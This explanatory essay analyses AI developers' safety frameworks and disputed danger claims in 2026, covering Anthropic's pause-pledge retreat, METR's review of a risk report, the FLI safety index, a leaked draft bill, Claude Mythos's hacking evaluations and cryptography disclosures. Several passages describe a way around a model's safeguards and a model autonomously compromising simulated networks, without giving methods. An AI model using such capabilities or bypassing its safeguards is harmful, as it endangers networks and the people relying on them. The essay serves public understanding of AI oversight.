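To write a safety framework, a company picks a kind of harm, such as a biological attack, and sets a capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely. The company then tests new models for that ability, ideally using versions that don't refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold, it has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model. Under the strictest frameworks, it also has to hold the model back until the safeguards are ready.

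The company makes nearly every decision under its own safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, describes who makes the final decision at each. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. The index's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and they found that Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, can ask for an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

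A safety framework should make a developer less likely to call an unsafe model safe, but only if outsiders would notice when the company broke its own rule. Outsiders need precise thresholds to notice this, and the index's reviewers found that companies rarely quantify them.

### Promises made and withdrawn

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, after METR helped develop the idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and Meta did so in February 2025. By June 2026, four of the nine companies in the index still had no framework, including France's Mistral and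 China's Z.ai, which had both signed the Seoul promise.

Meanwhile, the leading companies had loosened their most demanding commitments. The table lists the index reviewers' findings, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Promise to pause | What the company added or expanded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaced a promise to pause alone with one to consider pausing, depending on competitors | Outside reviews of its risk reports |
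| OpenAI | Left room to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do | A broader set of tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | In effect dropped the promise in earlier versions | Coverage of manipulation, misalignment and use inside the company |
| Meta | Weakened its promise | More detail on how it identifies risks; provisions on loss of control |

Anthropic made its change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. It includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and rules for publishing risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps that structure, including an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it described the policy as reinforcing what had worked and making the company's decisions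 more transparent and accountable.

One of the index's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI were less harsh in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not follow, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

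Anthropic's public withdrawal of its pledge to pause suggests that its staff expected somebody to hold them to it. The withdrawal damaged the company's reputation, and a company that had never meant to pause could have left the pledge on paper and found a reason to ignore it later. But Anthropic kept the pledge only until it threatened to become a burden, so readers have good reason to give less weight to similar pledges now.

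In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. Google DeepMind's chief executive had said in January that he would support a pause. The index objected that all three would stop only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. A developer can support a conditional pause with little effect on its own work while no such agreement is in sight.

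### Constraint, shield, barrier or advertisement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees his company's policies as real constraints. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he described trying to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, and complained that Anthropic's advocacy had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit the companies they govern). Others think companies use frameworks to keep governments away, burden smaller rivals, or sell products. A company with any of these motives would publish a framework and praise it, so what it does afterwards is more useful evidence of its motives.

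| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real constraint | The company delays or restricts a profitable release because of its own rule | It rewrites the rule as its models approach the threshold |
| Way to forestall regulation | It opposes laws that would enforce its own promises | It backs such laws |
| Burden on smaller rivals | It wants rules that cost small developers more and resists exemptions for them | It accepts exemptions, or large companies fight the rules |
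| Marketing | It keeps its promises vague and publicises the easy ones | It publishes its failures and lets outsiders criticise it in detail |

The frameworks have had mixed success in constraining the companies. When Mythos 5.1 crossed Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the company put safeguards in place, in line with its policy. But the most demanding commitment, to pause, did not hold at any of the four companies.

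The suspicion that companies want to forestall regulation fits some of them better than others. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an article on Amodei's essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should police itself at all. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company that meant to keep its promises had little reason to oppose it. According to the index, OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic's engagement with regulation was generally positive.

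David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden small companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). This is plausible, because audit costs don't shrink in proportion to a company's revenue. But it doesn't explain why the largest companies fought SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. If they had expected the bill to shut out competitors, at least some of them should have welcomed it.

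A reviewer for the index accused companies of "safety-washing", a form of marketing in which they present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Vague thresholds are consistent with that accusation, but also with honest uncertainty about where danger begins. Anthropic's publication of unflattering test results is some evidence against the accusation.

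Readers do not apply these interpretations evenly. OpenAI made its requirements depend on competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did, but a reviewer blamed Anthropic's change rather than OpenAI's for undermining everyone's frameworks. Anthropic had promised more, so its change was a bigger retreat, which may justify the difference. The reviewers also attributed the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mostly to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership. That is a reasonable way to judge a company's character, but a safeguard protects people equally well whether a company adopts it voluntarily or because regulation requires it.

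Anthropic has attracted opposite accusations over the same bill, SB 1047. Amodei described them in a post on X on 7 December 2026, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He recalled that he had proposed amendments because he thought the original bill could not become law, and that Anthropic then cautiously supported the amended version. Opponents of regulation attacked the company for helping the bill, and safety advocates attacked it for weakening the bill. If his account is right, people's views on regulation influenced which bad motive they attributed to Anthropic. Both sides could still have been partly right, since a moderately strict law can burden small developers while sparing large ones the toughest rules.

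Karpf raised a different problem with Amodei's call to slow the industry down, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would normally cost an AI company money, so calling for one seems to go against the company's own interest. That is less clear when the company is ahead, because it might keep its lead for longer if everyone slowed down together.

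### METR's review of a "very low" rating

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer show whether it had crossed the threshold. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the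 chance was 2% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%, so the survey could not establish that the risk was very low.

Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 out of 16. It also worried that contacting only the people whose answers implied higher risk could push the results downwards, although the summaries it saw showed no sign of strong pressure. Anthropic told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether stricter safeguards applied, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

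METR also had doubts about the argument, because AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example if models ran every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences without arguing for this.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Rejecting the rating because Anthropic had a product to sell would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the risk, even though the survey was not a good reason to accept it.

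The review shows part of Anthropic's response. METR sent the company a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, then published two versions, one on the report as it stood and one that assumed the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Because METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey count, it dropped one significant criticism and one minor one from the second version. It kept its criticisms of the survey's design and of the reasoning in both. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. A company using its framework only as marketing would have had little reason to let METR publish the review.

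### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades whole companies, whereas METR examined one argument closely. For the institute's summer 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, including risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. The institute gave them public evidence and the companies' survey answers.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Answered the survey |
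|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. These leanings are a reason to doubt the level of the grades more than the ranking, because a reviewer who thinks all advanced AI is dangerous would mark every company down. Anthropic's first place is more believable because the institute campaigns against much of what Anthropic does.

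The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may earn a better grade. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume the companies' official reports are truthful. A company that writes a lot about safety may therefore score higher than an equally careful one that writes little. But removing information sharing, one of the six categories, would lower Anthropic's score by only about 0.1 on a scale where an A is 4, and would not change the order of the top four.

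Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalised open models such as its own, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. It also said that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" was itself a risk. Open models are easier for outsiders to test, but customers can also remove their safeguards. In its reply, Mistral did not explain why it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

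The other companies also responded, in a sense, by participating. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside companies, though he has an obvious interest in believing so. Meta's improvement would fit his claim, but OpenAI's grade fell and xAI stopped answering the survey.

### The bill that Politico published

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion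 in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the journalist Hashim (2026) collected objections from Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, and Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes audits of AI companies. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a post. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted and disputed his post in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

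| Provision | Criticism | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators need no licence and meet no set standard | Bullock: they will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit | States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
| Commerce must persuade a federal court, which weighs the harm that blocking would do | Calvin: the court need not weigh the harm of leaving the model in use | Courts should apply a real test, but not one so strict that nobody uses the power |
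| The risk must exceed $1 billion or 50 casualties | Mowshowitz: the thresholds are too high | The figures come from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
| Federal law overrides state laws on advanced AI, and states cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Calvin: a court order against a developer would probably be harder to get than it is now | The wording was "not precise enough", and Anthropic will revise it |
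| Commerce can never set safety standards | Purser: federal rules should be able to evolve if they replace state ones | Later proposals will deal with some remaining problems |

Anyone can check these criticisms against the text, whatever they think of Anthropic or its critics. The critics then inferred a motive. Hashim thought the draft read as if business interests had won out over safety concerns, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic seemed to be putting its business first on the power to block models. They found faults in the bill and asked what would explain them, whereas a circumstantial ad hominem would be to reject the bill because a company had written it.

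Hashim mentioned two possible explanations. Anthropic might have wanted weak rules because they cost less to comply with, or it might have wanted protection from a government it had reason to fear. In June the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend Fable 5 within days of the model's release. A company in that position could want a judge to approve any future order even if it cared nothing about profit. But fear of the government does not explain the lack of standards for evaluators, which would mainly make audits easier to pass. That omission is the better evidence of a commercial motive, unless the draft was unfinished. But Hashim also credited the draft with stronger provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, all of which would create work for Anthropic.

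Anthropic's reputation made the reaction worse. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company long seen as promoting safety and now on the defensive. American Bazaar (2026) had reported in June that Anthropic was urging Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, and critics who had believed this felt misled. Many of Verasight's respondents already thought AI companies' proposed rules were self-serving, so much of the public would have been less surprised. Even the casualty threshold drew more criticism than it had in California's law. Mowshowitz accepted that the objections had been equally valid before, but argued that the politics had changed and safety advocates no longer needed to compromise so much.

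In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. He wrote that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill, and that the part overriding state laws was too broad. He added that he had not read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. This admission is more believable because it is embarrassing for a chief executive, but it also distances him from the text. In October, a spokesperson had told Politico that the bill represented proposals Anthropic had advocated since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". That statement is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of the document as not even a first draft of a full programme.

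Amodei also asked safety advocates not to dismiss Anthropic's views automatically as corporate interest, though he accepted that the company was not free of bias. Using the power to block models as an example, he argued that an agency that has to justify its decisions, for instance to a court, tends to be stricter than one that can block whatever it likes, which may become careless. People can assess this argument without trusting him. The history of drug regulation supports only part of it, because the FDA has to follow set procedures and give reasons but can refuse to approve a drug without first persuading a judge. His argument therefore supports making the government explain its decisions, but not necessarily making it win a court case before it can act.

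Cimino promised in October to revise the wording on state laws. By December, Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would draft legislation again, and thought a less formal framework might be more useful to Congress. He committed the company to supporting mandatory testing and audits, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states. Congress and state legislatures expect to consider several AI bills in the coming months. Anthropic's position on each will show whether it supports these measures when they are about to become law.

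## Disputed claims of danger and safety in 2026

Politico had published the text of Anthropic's draft bill, so anyone could read and judge it. In three other disputes of 2026, people had much less information and had to rely more on their opinions of the speakers. Anthropic was involved in all three. In April it warned about its own model, in June it defended a model that the US government had restricted, and in December it joined OpenAI in a statement that was both a warning and an assurance.

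### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A group of business partners would get access instead. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision a "terrifying warning sign".

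Outsiders could read Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, a few benchmark scores and descriptions of some of the flaws it had found, but most could not try the model. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, used this material to argue that Mythos was only a modest advance. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown flaws and scored 66.6% on a well-known cybersecurity test, against 83.1% for Mythos. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, also thought Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. Both men objected that Anthropic had demonstrated an attack with ordinary protections switched off.

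The objection about protections is strong, because an attack that works only without them is not yet a threat to most people. The benchmark objection is less clear, because a rise of 16 points, though it sounds modest, means that Mythos failed about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

Newport's most striking evidence was that small, cheap models, which anyone can download, had found the same flaws. A reader replied under his article that Aisle, the security company behind the experiment, had given those models the faulty piece of code, often with hints. Searching a whole program for a flaw is much harder. The reader added that a second confirmation, from the head of the AI company Hugging Face, only cited Aisle's experiment. Aisle has its own product for finding flaws, so it stood to gain if people thought they didn't need Mythos. Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount"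 what AI companies say until someone independent has verified it, but he had not applied that rule to Aisle.

Other critics focused on Anthropic's motives. In June, Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement, and described the company's method as "scare, hype, release". A poster in the forum thread *The Myth about Mythos* suspected instead that Anthropic had to ration the model because it was expensive to run.

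Whether the warning went against Anthropic's interest depends partly on whether that poster was right, which readers had no way to tell. *Against credulous AI hype* quotes the podcaster Robert Wiblin, who noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. Keeping its best model from most customers would normally cost a company growing that fast a lot of money, which would make the warning more believable. But if Anthropic couldn't have served those customers anyway, withholding the model cost it little money and brought it a great deal of publicity.

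### GPT-2 as a precedent

Marcus cited the precedent of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, then released it that November, and no disaster followed. Several people behind that announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic. Marcus thinks they have been running "literally the same play for seven years".

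The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence of a marketing trick, because a company that sincerely wanted time to build safeguards would also warn people, attract attention and eventually release the model. In June Anthropic released the same family of models to the public, with safeguards meant to block the most dangerous uses. An honest company and a cynical one would both do this, so the release hardly favours either explanation. Marcus also observed that the world had not ended in the two months since April. Very few people could use Mythos during that time, so the lack of a disaster is not evidence that the warning was false.

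GPT-2 shows that developers, even sincere ones, can overestimate a danger. In 2019 the public had no outside body that could test a model before its release, but by 2026 it did.

### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *That Mythos moment* that the institute had run the same kinds of test since 2023, and so could compare the model with its predecessors. The institute's task was to find out whether the model was a real step change, and it did not examine Anthropic's motives.

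The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" when such models were already improving fast. Mythos was the first model to take over an entire simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. However, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported that nobody was defending or monitoring the simulated networks.

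People drew different conclusions from this report. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought it supported Anthropic's claims, whereas the journalist Tom Quinn wrote that the question was still open, because the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. Both readings are fair, because Anthropic had claimed both that the model was unusually good at hacking and that it was too dangerous to release. The institute's tests confirmed the first claim, but no test of a model can settle the second, which depends on how good the world's defences are and how much risk people will accept.

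Later evidence mostly supported Anthropic. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed all of the institute's attack simulations. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. In February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then exceeded even the faster trend.

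In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme not yet used in any live product. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that outsiders can easily check a complete attack of this kind by running the code, without having to trust the company.

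These results rule out Newport's suggestion in April that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks. OpenAI also came to treat its own models in a similar way. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get the strongest features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The UK institute had no shares to sell, so commercial motives do not easily explain its results, even if OpenAI was copying publicity that had worked well for Anthropic.

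Outside confirmation was available within about a week of the announcement and influenced some people, including Willison, who cited it. Marcus's June article relies on Anthropic's incentives and past, which suggests that his opinion of the company influenced him more than the new results did.

### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, the US government warned that Anthropic's models were dangerous and Anthropic gave assurances of safety, two months after the company itself had called Mythos too dangerous. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

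The public saw almost no evidence. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details. Officials had told the company that they acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed the model's hacking abilities in only one specific case. It also believed that the method would produce similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

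If that was true, restricting Fable alone protected nobody, since an attacker could have used a rival's product. Specialists could test the claim, but ordinary readers couldn't, because publishing the method would have helped attackers. Some security experts backed Anthropic. Their support was stronger evidence than the company's own word if they had examined the method themselves, but not much stronger if they had only read the company's description.

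Each side had a plausible motive for misjudging the risk. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public that month, after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and a long shutdown could have scared investors away. The Trump administration had been quarrelling with the company since at least February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk".

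Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration and become a critic of its treatment of Anthropic, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also warned about AI-assisted attacks, saying that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They named no company. Their statement shows that officials with no quarrel with Anthropic shared the general worry, but not that this particular flaw was serious.

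The former Trump adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of acting against its own safety image. He had earlier accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", so he has accused the company of both exaggerating danger and playing it down. A company that says whatever suits it could do both, but a critic who already dislikes a company can also find a bad motive for whatever it says. These accusations alone aren't enough to tell which is happening here.

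The security researcher Peter Girnus put the charge of inconsistency more sharply. Anthropic had described its product "as a munition in every press release", he wrote, so it could hardly complain when a government believed it. This is a fair criticism of the company's public relations, but its claims were consistent, because a model can be dangerous even if a particular flaw in its safeguards is minor. In April the company had warned about what Mythos could do without safeguards. In June it was defending a version with safeguards, which, by the company's account, the method in question had bypassed in one case.

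The poster who suspected that Mythos was merely expensive to run thought even the ban helped Anthropic, because a story about a forbidden cyber-weapon was better for the share price than one about high running costs. Kahn thought the ban could put investors off. If a release, a refusal to release and a government ban all count as marketing, nothing the company does could count against the marketing theory, so the theory doesn't help in judging the next claim.

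People's reactions did not always match their earlier opinions of Anthropic. Marcus, one of the company's harshest critics, thought the government's action made little sense because it would drive away Chinese-born researchers and alarm investors. Newport, who had called the April warning overblown, gave his podcast episode about the ban the subtitle "Good Idea. Bad Execution." But both men were judging a policy, and they could hold these positions without believing Anthropic about the flaw. Verasight found that month that most of the public had no opinion on the model's safety.

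In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The journalist Tristan Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company had promised to give federal authorities new models to test before release, set up research teams to work on the government's concerns, and develop a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of such flaws.

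The quick reversal is some evidence that the flaw was minor, because the government would probably have kept the models offline for longer than 18 days if it had thought the flaw was grave. But this evidence is weak, since Anthropic might have fixed the flaw in the meantime, or the government might have wanted the promises more than the ban. Anthropic's concessions aren't an admission either, because it needed good relations with Washington before it could sell shares. As Bove reported it, the settlement covered how the two sides would work together but not who had been right in June.

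### A false alarm and a real one

In late November rumours spread that AI companies had learned to break the encryption that protects banking, private messages and much of the internet. On 26 November the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that several reliable sources had made him "virtually certain" that the companies were withholding major discoveries in cryptography. Other people turned this into a claim that one of the companies had cracked RSA, a widely used form of encryption.

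On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack that would require an impossibly large quantum computer. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security, and independent cryptographers agreed.

Critics were scathing the next day. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, accused Anthropic of running "a scare campaign around four useless crypto theory papers" and thought the stock market was rewarding it. Anthropic had by then sold shares to the public. The journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *Quantum Computing Encryption Circle Jerk*, argued that AI companies exploit a credulous press to justify their valuations. Paul Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t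 break anything*, listed others who gain from such scares, including governments, security firms and newspapers. His list is plausible, but these groups would also gain if the alarm were true.

Recht, Bode and Walsh had read the papers correctly, but they wrongly assumed that the papers were the discovery Aaronson had heard about. Because the publication was dull and the company had a motive for hype, they inferred that there was nothing more, though a company with that motive can also have a real discovery that it isn't allowed to describe. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. The rumour that RSA had been broken still had no public support, but Aaronson had been right that the companies were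 holding something back.

The table shows how little of what followed anyone outside could check.

| Date | Speaker | Warning | Assurance | What the public could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | A theoretical attack on newer encryption | No practical effect today | The four papers |
| 2 December | NSA and other US agencies | Discoveries affect some encryption in use; the most sensitive networks should switch faster | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Nothing about the discoveries |
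| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery is new, valid and separate from Anthropic's papers | No immediate threat | Nothing about the discoveries |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both found weaknesses, using unreleased models | The newest standards are unaffected; no immediate threat to the public | Later, whether they switch their own systems on time |

### The joint statement of 5 December

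Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The journalist Derek Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that nobody had said whether the discoveries crack the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

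Each part of the statement serves the companies' interests differently. The warning also advertises how good their unreleased models are at mathematics, so it deserves some of the skepticism due to any warning that benefits the speaker. The assurance calms customers and regulators. The part that serves the companies most directly is their argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. According to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the government had asked the companies to pause this line of work. The statement does not mention that request. The argument against slowing down may still be right, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cited, had made it that week.

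The companies' promised actions are more informative than their statements. They have promised to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. Rushing this change is expensive, and a company that had invented the weaknesses for publicity would have little reason to pay for it, so the promise supports the warning. It is harder to reconcile with the assurance, although a company can hurry to prepare for a danger that is still a year or two away.

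Two governments had already spoken by Saturday, when the statement came out, which probably explains why news reports about it do not mention the accusations of a publicity stunt from earlier in the week. The White House shared the statement on social media, and one US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) that people didn't need to hoard food.

### What Britain's confirmation added

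Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery two days earlier. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse was confirming the NSA's warning, since the companies had not yet said publicly that they had made the discovery. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the *Financial Times* reported the companies' role that same day.

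Some of what Whitehouse said was useful whether or not his agency had checked the mathematics. He distinguished the new discovery from the lattice papers, which the critics had mocked. He also said that about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, a reason for calm that didn't depend on trusting an AI company. His agency has no AI models to sell and doesn't answer to the Trump administration, so listeners who distrusted the companies or the White House had a third source.

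Whitehouse's agency was not a fully independent source. He said it had heard about the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, he referred the question to the NSA. He called the discovery valid, which suggests that somebody had checked it, but he didn't say that his own staff had.

How far the British agency's confirmation should move a listener depends heavily on whether the agency tested the work itself. Suppose a listener thought the discovery was equally likely to be real or false, and that the NSA would announce every real discovery and three in ten false ones. The NSA's announcement would raise the listener's belief that the discovery was real to 77%. If the British agency had tested the work itself, and would endorse every real discovery but only one in ten false ones, its confirmation would raise that belief to 97%. If it was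 only repeating the NSA's conclusion, belief should stay at 77%. A listener who thought the agency was equally likely to have tested the work or repeated the conclusion should end up at about 86%.

The British agency also had an interest in the warning being believed. It wants organisations to adopt the new encryption, and Whitehouse used the occasion to insist that its deadlines "aren't optional". This makes its assurance that there was no immediate threat more credible, because a body that only wanted to hurry people would not have given it. The agency also left its timetable unchanged, with the most important systems due to switch by the end of 2030. The AI companies' own deadline is more than three years earlier. They may know something more alarming than the agency does, or two rich technology companies may just be able to move faster than a whole country.

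### Whom people believed

No survey has yet measured how the public received any of this, so the evidence is a handful of reactions from specialists and investors. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews and Erica Portnoy called the news "a big deal, but not the end of the world". They published the article two days before the companies' statement, so they can't have relied on that statement.

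In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) wrote that the NSA was the most useful source of technical information that week, even though many cryptographers regard it as hostile because it has secretly weakened encryption in the past. NIST, the civilian agency that sets American encryption standards, published only one short statement, and most academic cryptographers kept quiet. Specialists who distrusted the NSA still studied its guidance for clues. One of them, Filippo Valsorda, inferred from the algorithms it flagged that the undisclosed discovery might affect a common form of encryption based on elliptic curves. Readers can learn from a statement in this way without trusting its source, provided it contains enough detail.

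The security expert Bruce Schneier reacted to both of Anthropic's warnings. In April he said, "You don't need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found." In December he reported hearing from a reliable source that one widely used elliptic curve was broken, though he cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. The companies had a similar commercial interest on both occasions, but Schneier had different evidence in December, including a private source he trusted.

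Investors heard the warning and the assurance at almost the same time and reacted mainly to the warning. Caputo and colleagues reported that Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, plunged while shares in cybersecurity firms soared. Investors may still have believed the assurance, since they could accept that there was no immediate threat and still sell an asset whose cryptography may need replacing within a few years.

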